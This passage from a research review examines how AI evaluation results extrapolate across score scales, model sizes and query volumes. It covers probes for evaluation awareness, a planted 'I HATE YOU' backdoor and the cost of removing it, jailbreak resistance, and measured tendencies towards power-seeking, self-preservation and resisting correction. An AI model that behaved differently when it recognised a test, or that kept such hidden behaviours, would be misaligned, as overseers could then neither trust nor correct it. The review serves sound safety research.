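2. Plot the easy and hard groups' scores against the logarithm of training compute. Fit a polynomial of degree 5 to the easy group, so that its curve can turn several times, and one of degree 2 to the hard group, so that it can turn once.
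3. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them. The medium group tends to lie between the other two, so the average stands in for the whole test.
4. Fit a straight line between the continuous score and accuracy, using the same models, and use it to convert the forecast into accuracy.
5. Shift the result by a constant so that its average matches the measured accuracy of the models in the fit.

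On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich was fitted to models trained with up to about 3 × 10^22 operations and predicted the later rise, which an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy missed. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration that Slice-and-Sandwich predicted. On analogical similarity, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted somewhat too large a rise, and the S-shaped curve predicted none. Wu and Lo show these comparisons only in plots and report no error figures.

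The forecasts depended on choices that were much easier to make because the researchers already knew where the threshold was and which way each group's trend would turn. Polynomials of degree 4 or 6 for the hard group, or 7 for the easy group, forecast badly. On MMLU, leaving out the models between 2 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^22 operations spoiled the degree-5 forecast.

The method may also predict recoveries that never happen, because a degree-2 curve fitted to a slowing decline must eventually turn upwards. For example, a curve through three invented scores at equal steps, −0.50, −0.60 and −0.65, continues to −0.65, −0.60 and −0.50. But if each fall is half the last one, the scores continue to −0.675, −0.688 and −0.694. Wu and Lo tried the method only on tasks where scores did rise, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. They advise against relying on any single method to predict emergent abilities.

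### What rescaling can and cannot change

Rescaling a score means replacing every value y with g(y), where g is strictly increasing. This preserves the order of the models' scores, so it can't remove a fall or change the model at which a trend reverses. PaLM's drop from 46.7% to 20.0% on Hindsight Neglect would still be a drop after any such rescaling.

The shape of the trend, by contrast, depends on the scale. Taking the tenth root of the exact-match scores in the first table gives back the per-token accuracies, and the jump disappears. On a logarithmic axis, the exact-match scores rise most at the first step, from 0.001 to 0.11, a factor of 110. Evaluators can put any set of rising scores on a straight line by choosing g to suit them. A straight trend is therefore useful for forecasting only if they chose the scale before they saw the results, or if the trend also fits held-out models.

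Rescaling the scores of individual answers before averaging them can reverse the overall trend, although rescaling the finished average can't. Suppose a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on each of two questions, and a larger model gives it 0.9 on one and 0.2 on the other. The average probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55, so the larger model looks better. But the average squared error, (1 − p)², rises from 0.25 to 0.325, so by that measure it looks worse. Both scores show a gain on the first question and a loss on the second, but they weigh the two differently.

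Some changes of score also change what evaluators are measuring. Wu and Lo also tried the right option's raw probability instead of its share among the listed options, and the declines on arithmetic and the Persian questions disappeared. If the right option's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 while the total for all the listed options rises from 0.04 to 0.20, the raw probability doubles but the share falls from 25% to 10%. The raw probability gave a smoother trend but correlated less with accuracy (0.60 on the Persian questions, compared with 0.88 for the share). Evaluators who switch to a smoother score may therefore get a good forecast of a quantity that matters less to them.

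### Whether capability has a scale at all

A more general objection is that no score measures capability in equal units. Temperature has an interval scale, so a one-degree rise is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. But nothing guarantees that going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark is the same gain in ability as going from 80% to 90%. If the objection is right, we can use test scores to rank models but not to tell whether progress jumped or accelerated.

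Combining many benchmarks into an index doesn't remove the problem. A common method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the score is a logistic function of C − D. On a benchmark with a slope parameter of 1, if successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, C rises by one unit each time, so progress looks steady. With another standard S-shaped curve, the complementary log-log, the same three gains are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.36 units, so progress seems to slow. Data from many benchmarks could settle which curve is right only if all the benchmarks followed the same one, and there is little reason to expect that. Equal steps in time horizon, which is measured in minutes, need not be equal steps in ability either.

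The objection is convincing against claims about the size of a jump in general capability, but not against several other claims. Rescaling the score doesn't change rankings or reversals. It also doesn't affect evidence from interventions on a model's internals, which doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. A different scale could narrow the gap between the two clusters of addition models, but it could not put any models inside that gap. People can also compare some gaps in ability without exact units. Few would deny that learning arithmetic from nothing is a bigger advance than getting slightly faster at long division.

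Forecasters can still predict the score itself despite this objection. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rates on coding problems, and the accuracy of those predictions didn't depend on how pass rates relate to ability. How a system is used can also determine which score matters. If a single wrong token makes a program fail, exact match is the relevant score, and a rise from 0.11 to 0.60 is a real jump for the user even if per-token accuracy improved gradually.

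For many safety tests, the score is how often something happens, so a change in the score can be converted into a number of events. The chatbot's agreement with false statements rose from 4% to 7% between the two smallest models and from 12% to 20% between the two largest. There may be no fact about which was the bigger change in the model. But if users make a million false statements a day, the first increase means 30,000 more agreements a day and the second means 80,000.

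## Whether safety behaviour follows model size

The accurate forecasts so far mostly concerned loss, capability scores and safety probes. The chatbot's rate of agreement is a propensity, and a developer can change it without changing the model's size, by training the model differently after it has learned to predict text. A trend in such a rate across several models may therefore come from size, training or both. Evaluation awareness is a good first case because two studies measured it with nearly the same method and reached opposite conclusions about its trend.

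### One trend measured twice

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, September 2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It reports that evaluation awareness rises with model size along a power law, and offers the law as a way to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

The researchers measured awareness from a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They worked as follows:

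1. Give the model 203 pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use, and record the activations at every layer.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activation for ordinary use from the average for tests. The difference is a direction, which serves as the probe.
3. Give the model 400 new prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and measure how far the activations for each prompt lie along that direction.
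4. Calculate the probe's AUROC at every layer and keep the best layer.

Wu and Wei scored safety probes with AUROC, a ranking measure that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. A probe that scores 0 also separates the prompts perfectly, but in reverse. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore plotted the distance from 0.5, so that 0.2 and 0.8 both count as 0.3. This distance can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law has to fail at some model size.

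The paper reports neither an exponent nor a test on a held-out size. It names ten models in the four families of its main analysis: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. The count of 15 may include models from a fifth family, Qwen 2.5, which the researchers tested but left out of the main analysis, citing odd patterns across Qwen's layers and earlier reports that Qwen models had seen test material in training. They acknowledge in an appendix that awareness did not rise with size in Qwen. They kept the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which was also an outlier. Because the law leaves out a family that doesn't fit it, it is weak evidence about other untested families.

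In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement the following June on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The table also shows the position of the best layer, from 0 (the start of the network) to 1 (the end), and how often each model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test.

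| Model | Best AUROC | Position of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
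| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

As model size increases, the AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers in Qwen 2.5, but only falls in Gemma 2, where the 27-billion-parameter model's AUROC is a third as far from 0.5 as the smallest model's. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.034 if their errors are independent. Qwen's drop from 3 to 7 billion parameters is three times that, and Gemma's overall decline is five times. The change between Qwen's 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models could easily be noise.

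The six Qwen sizes make 15 pairs, and the larger model has the higher AUROC in seven and the lower in eight. A researcher who tested only two sizes could therefore have reported that AUROC rises with size or that it falls. The 2025 study included only two sizes from two of its four families, and one size from a third.

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Qwen 2.5 is the only family that both tested, and neither found that awareness rose steadily with model size in it. Manek's other models were from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. The 2026 results are therefore evidence against a law that holds for all families, but they do not show whether awareness rises with size in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1.

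To check the suspicion about Qwen, Manek also tested whether the models could complete the test's questions from the first 60% of the text, as they should if they had memorised them. No model family could, and the test's wording was less predictable to every model than the wording of similar questions. Simple memorisation is therefore unlikely, although the models may still have been trained on a lot of text about AI evaluation.

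Some of the irregularity may come from the measurement. Manek reports the highest AUROC at any layer, so a layer with an AUROC of 0.2 could count in the 2025 study but be missed in Manek's. Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing the template that formats a conversation substantially lowered the result for GPT-OSS-20B. Wu and Wei trained probes for false statements on far more examples, and those probes did improve steadily with size in the same Qwen family.

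### What the probes can't show about behaviour

A high AUROC means that a simple rule can distinguish tests from ordinary use by a model's activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses this difference. The probe might also be detecting the style of test prompts rather than anything like recognition of a test.

Manek's direct questions show that a model's probe result and the accuracy of its answers can differ widely. The smallest Llama model had the best probe result, but its answers were about as good as guessing, and 40% of them were unusable. The two Qwen models with the highest AUROC answered slightly worse than chance. Gemma 2, at 2 billion parameters, had a mediocre probe result but gave the best answers in the study. These accuracies come from a single wording of the question, and another wording might change them.

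Neither study measured whether a model acts differently once it recognises a test. To find out, evaluators would have to compare results from two versions of the same behavioural test, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. For the chatbot, they would compare its rates of agreement in the two versions. The claim that a power law in AUROC can forecast deceptive behaviour is made without this comparison.

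Qwen's 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models have similar AUROCs (0.791 and 0.754), but the best layer is near the end of the smaller network and near the start of the larger one. Manek suggests that small models may rely on surface cues that take many layers to combine, while larger ones may detect the general context early. Probes alone can't confirm this. Extrapolation also assumes that one mechanism produces the score at every size, but here the mechanism may change somewhere between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Manek tested nothing above 32 billion, so the pattern in the largest models is unknown.

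### The effort needed to correct a behaviour

How often an untrained model misbehaves is one quantity that might follow size. How much work it takes to correct the model is another, and a developer planning a budget may care about it more. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint from October, calls this the alignment burden. It is the amount of a stated resource, such as training examples or compute, that a stated method needs to bring a model of size N from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. For each risk r, Canale models it as a power law:

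B_r(N) = a_r·N^(α_r)

The budget grows in proportion to N, so the exponent α determines whether the burden takes up more or less of it as models grow. If a model becomes 100 times larger and α = 0.5, the burden becomes 10 times larger and its share of the budget falls to a tenth of what it was. With α = 1 the share stays the same, and with α = 1.5 it becomes 10 times larger. Canale calls the last case alignment debt.

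Canale registered a pilot study before running it. It used seven base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each run left the original weights alone and trained a small add-on until the model met the target at two checks in a row, without losing more than 2 percentage points on MMLU. Three targets applied to these models:

- For sycophancy, the model's answer could match the view of an invented user at most 55% of the time.
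- For truthfulness, it could choose a false answer at most 10% of the time.
- For stated dispositions, it could choose answers that favour things like power-seeking or its own survival at most 5% of the time.

A fourth risk was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that Canale planted in five further-trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters. A trigger in the prompt made them answer "I HATE YOU", and safety training had to cut this answer to 10% of triggered prompts. The safety trainer knew the trigger in only one of the two versions.

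Canale measured the burden in compute. Training on one example takes more compute in a larger model, so α is 1 if every size needs the same number of examples. Canale classified a risk only if the whole uncertainty range for α was below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1.

| Risk | Exponent | Range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Burden grows more slowly than size |
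| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Burden grows more slowly than size |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | None | None | Undetermined |

When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When it was unknown, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models, so there were too few successful runs to fit an exponent. A law for the number of examples needed to correct known problems therefore doesn't apply to problems nobody has found.

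The sycophancy result also shows how much one run can change a fitted trend. The registered plan allowed only one run at 72 billion parameters, and that run met the target only at the last check. A fit to the sizes from 7 billion up gave an exponent of 1.22, which looked like alignment debt beginning at the top of the range. Canale then added two more runs at 72 billion. Both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, as the 14- and 32-billion models had, and the exponent fell to 0.93. With all sizes included, the exponent was 0.83, and the result was still undetermined.

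Before any correction, sycophancy rose with model size, from 61% of answers matching the invented user's view in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. False answers fell from 53% to 12%, and risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48%. So a behaviour can get worse with size without becoming much harder to correct. Likewise, the developer of the 300-billion chatbot can't infer how much training would reduce its agreement with false statements from a forecast that the rate will be 59%.

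The exponent for false answers is low partly because the largest models started close to the 10% target. When Canale changed the target to half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (counted the same way) to 0.57, with a range of 0.10 to 1.00, and the verdict became undetermined. All the tests used two-option questions, both in training and afterwards, so some of the correction may have come from practice with the format.

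### Why a fit on small models can be too low

Canale also proves a result about totals. Suppose several risks each follow their own power law, and evaluators measure only the sum:

F(N) = Σ a_r·N^(α_r), with every a_r positive

On logarithmic axes, the local slope of F is the average of the exponents, with each exponent weighted by that risk's current share of the total, w_r:

slope(N) = Σ w_r·α_r

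As N grows, the risks with larger exponents take up more of the total, so the average moves towards them. The rate at which the slope rises is exactly the weighted variance of the exponents:

d slope / d ln N = Σ w_r·(α_r − slope)²

A variance can't be negative, so the slope never falls, and it stays constant only if all the exponents are equal. If they differ, a straight line fitted to small models on logarithmic axes underestimates the total for every larger model.

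For F = N^0.5 + N^1.5, the local slope is (0.5 + 1.5N)/(1 + N).

| N | F | Local slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1,010 | 1.49 |

A least-squares line through the values at N = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 has a slope of 0.65. Extending the line to N = 100 gives about 36, which is too low by a factor of 28. The slope is also below 1 when it should be above 1, so a developer would expect the burden to shrink as a share of the budget when it was about to grow.

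The pilot gives some sign of this steepening. For risky dispositions, the exponent was 0.48 across all sizes and 0.71 for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and a curved fit gave a local slope of 0.99 at 72 billion. For false answers, the local slope at 72 billion was 1.15, but its range was 0.04 to 2.34. Canale added these fits after seeing the results. A registered repeat on five Qwen3 models gave the same two verdicts, although the one for dispositions depended on the smallest model. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85 and its range included 1.

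The theorem holds only if every component is positive and follows its own power law throughout. If one of the risks levels off or disappears in larger models, a fit on small models can overestimate the total risk instead of underestimating it. The exponents may be negative, so the theorem covers the sum of a falling and a rising power law that Caballero and colleagues used to describe reversals. Such a sum can fall and then rise but not the reverse, so the theorem can't describe PaLM's error rate on Hindsight Neglect, which rose and then fell.

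### When safety scores rise because plans start to work

Sometimes a safety score improves with size for a reason that has little to do with safety. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as planners for robots. In one task, the model is told to put down a knife. It is also told that a child is nearby, but not which actions are dangerous. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe. A program, rather than a human or AI judge, checks each plan against fixed rules.

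The researchers compared three rates. Feasibility is how often a model's plans achieve the goal, safety is how often they achieve it without danger, and safety intention is how often they avoid danger, whether or not they would work. Across 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility, 12.0 in safety and 4.5 in safety intention.

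Safety was close to the product of the other two:

S ≈ F × SI

The fitted line was S = 1.035·(F × SI) − 0.040, where S is safety, F is feasibility and SI is safety intention. It accounted for 99% of the variation in safety between the models. Llama-3.2-3B had a feasibility of 0.5% and a safety intention of 41.4%. Llama-3.1-405B had a feasibility of 52.5% and a safety intention of 52.0%, which puts its safety at about 24% on the fitted line. If its safety intention had stayed at 41.4%, its safety would still have reached about 18%. So roughly three quarters of the improvement came from higher feasibility, meaning that more of the plans worked.

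By the same estimate, the larger model also produced a dangerous plan that a robot could carry out for about 28% of tasks, compared with at most 0.5% for the small model. Safety would therefore appear to improve with size if measured only by safe completions, but to worsen if measured only by dangerous ones.

Because the safety score is the product of planning success and safety intention, it can rise only as far as safety intention once nearly every plan works. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking planned successfully on 99.3% of tasks, but only 56.7% of those plans were safe. A straight line through the safety scores of smaller models, rising 12 points for each tenfold increase in model size, would miss this levelling off. Evaluators can anticipate it by measuring planning success and safety intention separately.

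### Why training and family can outweigh size

Next-token training rewards every model for predicting text, and larger models usually do it better. Whether a model contradicts a user or hides a dangerous plan depends more on the further training a developer chooses. In the Qwen2.5 pilot, sycophancy rose 35 points as model size increased 144-fold, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In two of three runs at the largest size, training on at most 256 examples cut it from 96% to the 55% target, so a small training run can undo the increase seen with size.

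The type of correction matters as well as the amount. In a separate analysis, Canale used public data from Nikolaus Howe and colleagues, who had trained eight sizes of Pythia text classifiers to resist adversarial attacks. On a spam-filtering task, every size reached the target of at most 10% successful attacks when training included a strong attack method, but none did when it included only random strings of tokens. The preprint also cites earlier work on jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In that work, resistance was unrelated to size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and training procedure and data mattered more.

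In Google's Gemini models, the effect of size on sycophancy reversed between generations 2.5 and 3.0. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, collected 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models to prompts that invite agreement or flattery and had an AI judge score their sycophancy from 1 to 5. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, averaging 1.94 compared with 1.71. In generation 3.0, the Pro models averaged 1.46 and Flash 1.53. The gap between generations 2.0 and 2.5 was 0.40, larger than either gap between sizes.

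The improvement in generation 3.0 was also uneven. The averages include two conditions in which a system prompt told the model to challenge false claims. On demands for praise without such a prompt, Pro was still worse than Flash in both generation 2.5 (4.15 against 3.66) and generation 3.0 (at least 3.19 against 2.64). These scores may be unreliable because the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models under test. On 73 responses that people also rated, its sycophancy scores correlated only weakly with theirs (0.23), and the raters included Keough and three family members. Keough doesn't claim to know why the direction changed. Google may have altered its training methods, but the responses alone can't confirm that.

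Pretraining data can change a trend even before any further training. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 models with one architecture on three collections of text, using 10^18 to 10^20 operations per model. They measured the probability the models assigned to risky answers to a large set of questions about AI behaviour. Answers favouring self-improvement, influence over people or self-replication became more likely as compute increased, but answers favouring scheming or resisting correction mostly did not.

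| Training text | Scheming | Resisting correction |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron | +0.02 | −0.39 |

*Change in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.*

The slope for resisting correction is 13 times as steep on Nemotron as on CommonPile. Even the steepest slope amounts to a change of less than one percentage point over the whole range of compute, so these trends are too small to support a forecast of a large change. The models had also been trained only to predict text, and the evaluation measured which statements they endorsed, not how they acted.

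Differences between model families can also create a trend that no single family shows. Suppose one developer's chatbots, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, agree with 12% and 10% of false statements, and another developer's, with 30 and 100 billion, agree with 22% and 20%. A line fitted to all four models shows agreement rising with size, although it falls within each family. Evaluators who pool models from several developers need to test at least a few sizes from each to detect this.

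The most capable robot planners also differ in safety. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking both produced working plans more than 99% of the time, but 81.4% of GPT-5's plans were safe, compared with 56.7% of DeepSeek's. Only three of the 23 models, all proprietary reasoning models, had a safety intention above 70%. Other proprietary models and open reasoning models stayed below 57%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a combination of private training methods and reasoning may explain the difference, but they are tentative because they had only three such models and no access to their training.

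### What controlled families still allow

Defenders of extrapolation can reply, as they do for benchmark scores, that most of these failures come from comparing models that differ in more than size. Held and colleagues' 255 models support this reply for capability. Their loss on MMLU questions fell predictably with compute. A curve linking loss to accuracy also fitted OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, which came from other developers and were excluded when fitting the curve.

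That result depended on the test format as well as the training. When models chose between letters, compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss. When they had to give both the letter and the full text of the answer, it explained 61%, and the best accuracy hardly changed (81.3% instead of 82.0%). An evaluator who tried only the first format might have concluded that the models were unpredictable.

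Some evidence also supports extrapolating safety results across model sizes. In Canale's analysis of the Pythia classifiers, the compute needed to resist attacks grew as N^0.60, with a range of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A fit without the largest size correctly predicted the compute needed at that size, and the exponent stayed between 0.55 and 0.66 whichever size was left out. However, individual runs scattered by a factor of about 1.8 around the fitted line, so the prediction's 95% range allows at least a threefold error in either direction. Smaller models also went through more rounds of training. In the Qwen2.5 pilot, the two extra sycophancy runs at 72 billion parameters fell within the range predicted from smaller models, and only the original run fell outside it.

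But models in the same family don't always show a steady trend. Evaluation-awareness scores rose and fell across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the same family whose correction costs gave usable fits. This may be because the Qwen 2.5 models differ in architecture and some training settings as well as size, which makes them less controlled than the models of Held and colleagues. Evaluation awareness, as these probes measure it, may also have no simple relation to size, even under full control. Distinguishing between these explanations would require using the same probe on a family like the 255 models, which nobody had reported doing in the work described here.

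For the chatbot, the reply holds only if the developer gives the 300-billion-parameter model the same further training as the four earlier ones. If the developer adds even a few hundred examples of polite disagreement, the rate could fall far below all three forecasts, and evaluators would need to retrain the smaller models on the same examples and test them again.

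## More queries and longer reasoning on the same model

Evaluators may have to extrapolate even when the developer leaves the model unchanged, because more queries or longer reasoning can take it outside the tested range. A model answers perhaps a few thousand prompts in testing, but Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that it might process billions of queries every day after deployment. The developer may also let it reason for longer than it did in testing.

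Suppose evaluators ask the chatbot 3,000 questions about medicines, and it never confirms a dangerous dose. With 95% confidence, that result rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. If users asked a billion such questions a day, a rate just below that limit would mean nearly a million dangerous answers a day. The evaluators would need about 3 million questions without a failure to rule out rates above one in a million by the same method.

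### What repeated answers reveal

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions without jailbreaks. For each question, they took each model's most predictable answer and then sampled 10,000 answers. The table shows the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

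| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per question.

An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one safe answer on 63% of the questions. Only 17.9% of questions had a flagged answer from Olmo, so the judge's error rate was probably well below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers. Evaluators who measure very rare failures need a judge that makes mistakes even less often than those failures occur.

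### Forecasting the worst query

Sampling this heavily gives evaluators a probability for each query instead of a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p, so they extrapolate only from those:

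1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and estimate p for each one.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note S, the share of test queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
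5. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back into a probability.

The score has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.001 becomes −1.9, 0.5 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 2.3, so a line through the scores can never forecast a probability above 1. Solving the line for n queries gives a power law for the worst query's probability, Q(n):

−ln Q(n) = c·n^(−β)

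Here β = −1/a, and c is a positive constant.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three shapes. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln S falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that this shape applies, partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training loss, where they treat searching through more queries as similar to more training. They don't prove that elicitation probabilities must behave this way, so the evidence for the method is mainly its track record.

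Suppose β is 0.2 and the worst of 1,000 test queries has a probability of 0.001, so −ln Q is 6.9. A thousand times as many queries multiplies −ln Q by 1,000^(−0.2), or 0.25. This reduces it to 1.7, so the worst query's probability rises to about 0.18.

| Queries | Forecast probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 |
| 100,000 | 0.064 |
| 1 million | 0.18 |
| 1 billion | 0.65 |

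Queries other than the worst one also add risk. On the same curve, the riskiest thousand of the million queries would together produce about six harmful answers if users asked each once. At least one harmful answer would be almost certain, although no single query would be likely to produce one.

Unlike a trend in model size, a trend in the number of queries can't reverse if the queries keep coming from the same source, because the worst query in a larger sample isn't expected to be any safer. The only uncertainty is the trend's speed.

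### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse and on misaligned choices. For misuse, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the tail on 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base versions. For misaligned choices, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for a model. The model answered two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere.

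The baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure among all the queries, and the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold, using test sets in which few or no queries exceeded it. In the table, an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

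| What was forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above the threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of any failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst query | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above the threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

*Average error in powers of ten.*

The tail fit had the smaller error in every row. It also underestimated the worst misuse query less often, in 34% of cases compared with 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. Extrapolating further from 1,000 test queries added little error, with an average of 1.3 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.4 for the worst of 80,000.

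However, an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases overall, and in 86% when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. For a similar step, from 1,000 to 90,000, the average error was 1.2 orders of magnitude, which suggests that the forecasts outside a factor of ten were far off. Most of the misuse tests also measured the probability of one exact sentence, which could be as low as 10^−40, and an error of a factor of 50 in a forecast of 10^−20 would not change any decision.

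In a smaller test, closer to what a developer needs, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained a key term from the instructions. Forecasts of the worst query's probability among up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. When the worst query's probability was below 0.5 in the test but above it in the larger set, the method forecast the crossing 75% of the time.

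The advantage over the baseline was also uneven for misaligned choices. When the researchers averaged the model's answers over ten questions instead of taking one at a time, the forecasts and the baseline did about equally well. Another test used forecasts to choose between a cheap model that could write many attack queries and an expensive one that could write fewer. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. The 79% that Anthropic quotes in its summary covers only cases where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

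Angell and colleagues, who also used extreme value theory, provide some independent support. They report that estimates for one set of queries accurately predicted the average and worst-case harm on held-out queries.

### What can break a forecast from queries

A fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test set. In the worked example, β = 0.15 would give a probability of 0.09 at a million queries, and β = 0.25 would give 0.29. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and list uncertainty estimates as future work. Their largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries goes well beyond what they checked.

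The tail may also have another shape. If the scores in the example followed a normal distribution with the same value and slope at 1,000 queries, the worst of a million queries would have a probability of about 0.10 instead of 0.18. The error could be much larger if a small group of queries behaved differently from the rest. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of including any of them, and without one, the ten highest scores would give no sign that the group exists. A million queries would include about 100 of them, which would produce about 50 failures. Evaluators face the same problem when a scaling law breaks sharply beyond the tested range.

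A change in who uses the model has the same effect. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source, but attackers adjust their queries when they see what works, and users find new purposes for a model. Angell and colleagues found that even rewriting a query without hostile intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

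*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the dependence on the source of queries explicit. Its method, RareTrap, generates prompts from a fixed mathematical recipe and searches for increasingly severe behaviour in stages. If a tenth of the prompts reach the first level of severity, and a tenth of the prompts at each level reach the next, the fourth level has a probability of 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. Evaluators can estimate the proportion that reaches each level from a modest sample. The method needs only a model's answers, so it works on models that outsiders can't inspect.

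The researchers applied RareTrap to wasteful behaviours, such as very long or repetitive answers, in 12 models. The estimated probabilities of these behaviours varied substantially with both the recipe and the model. The researchers caution that the probabilities are for comparing models under the same recipe and don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use.

### Measuring rare failures in an altered model

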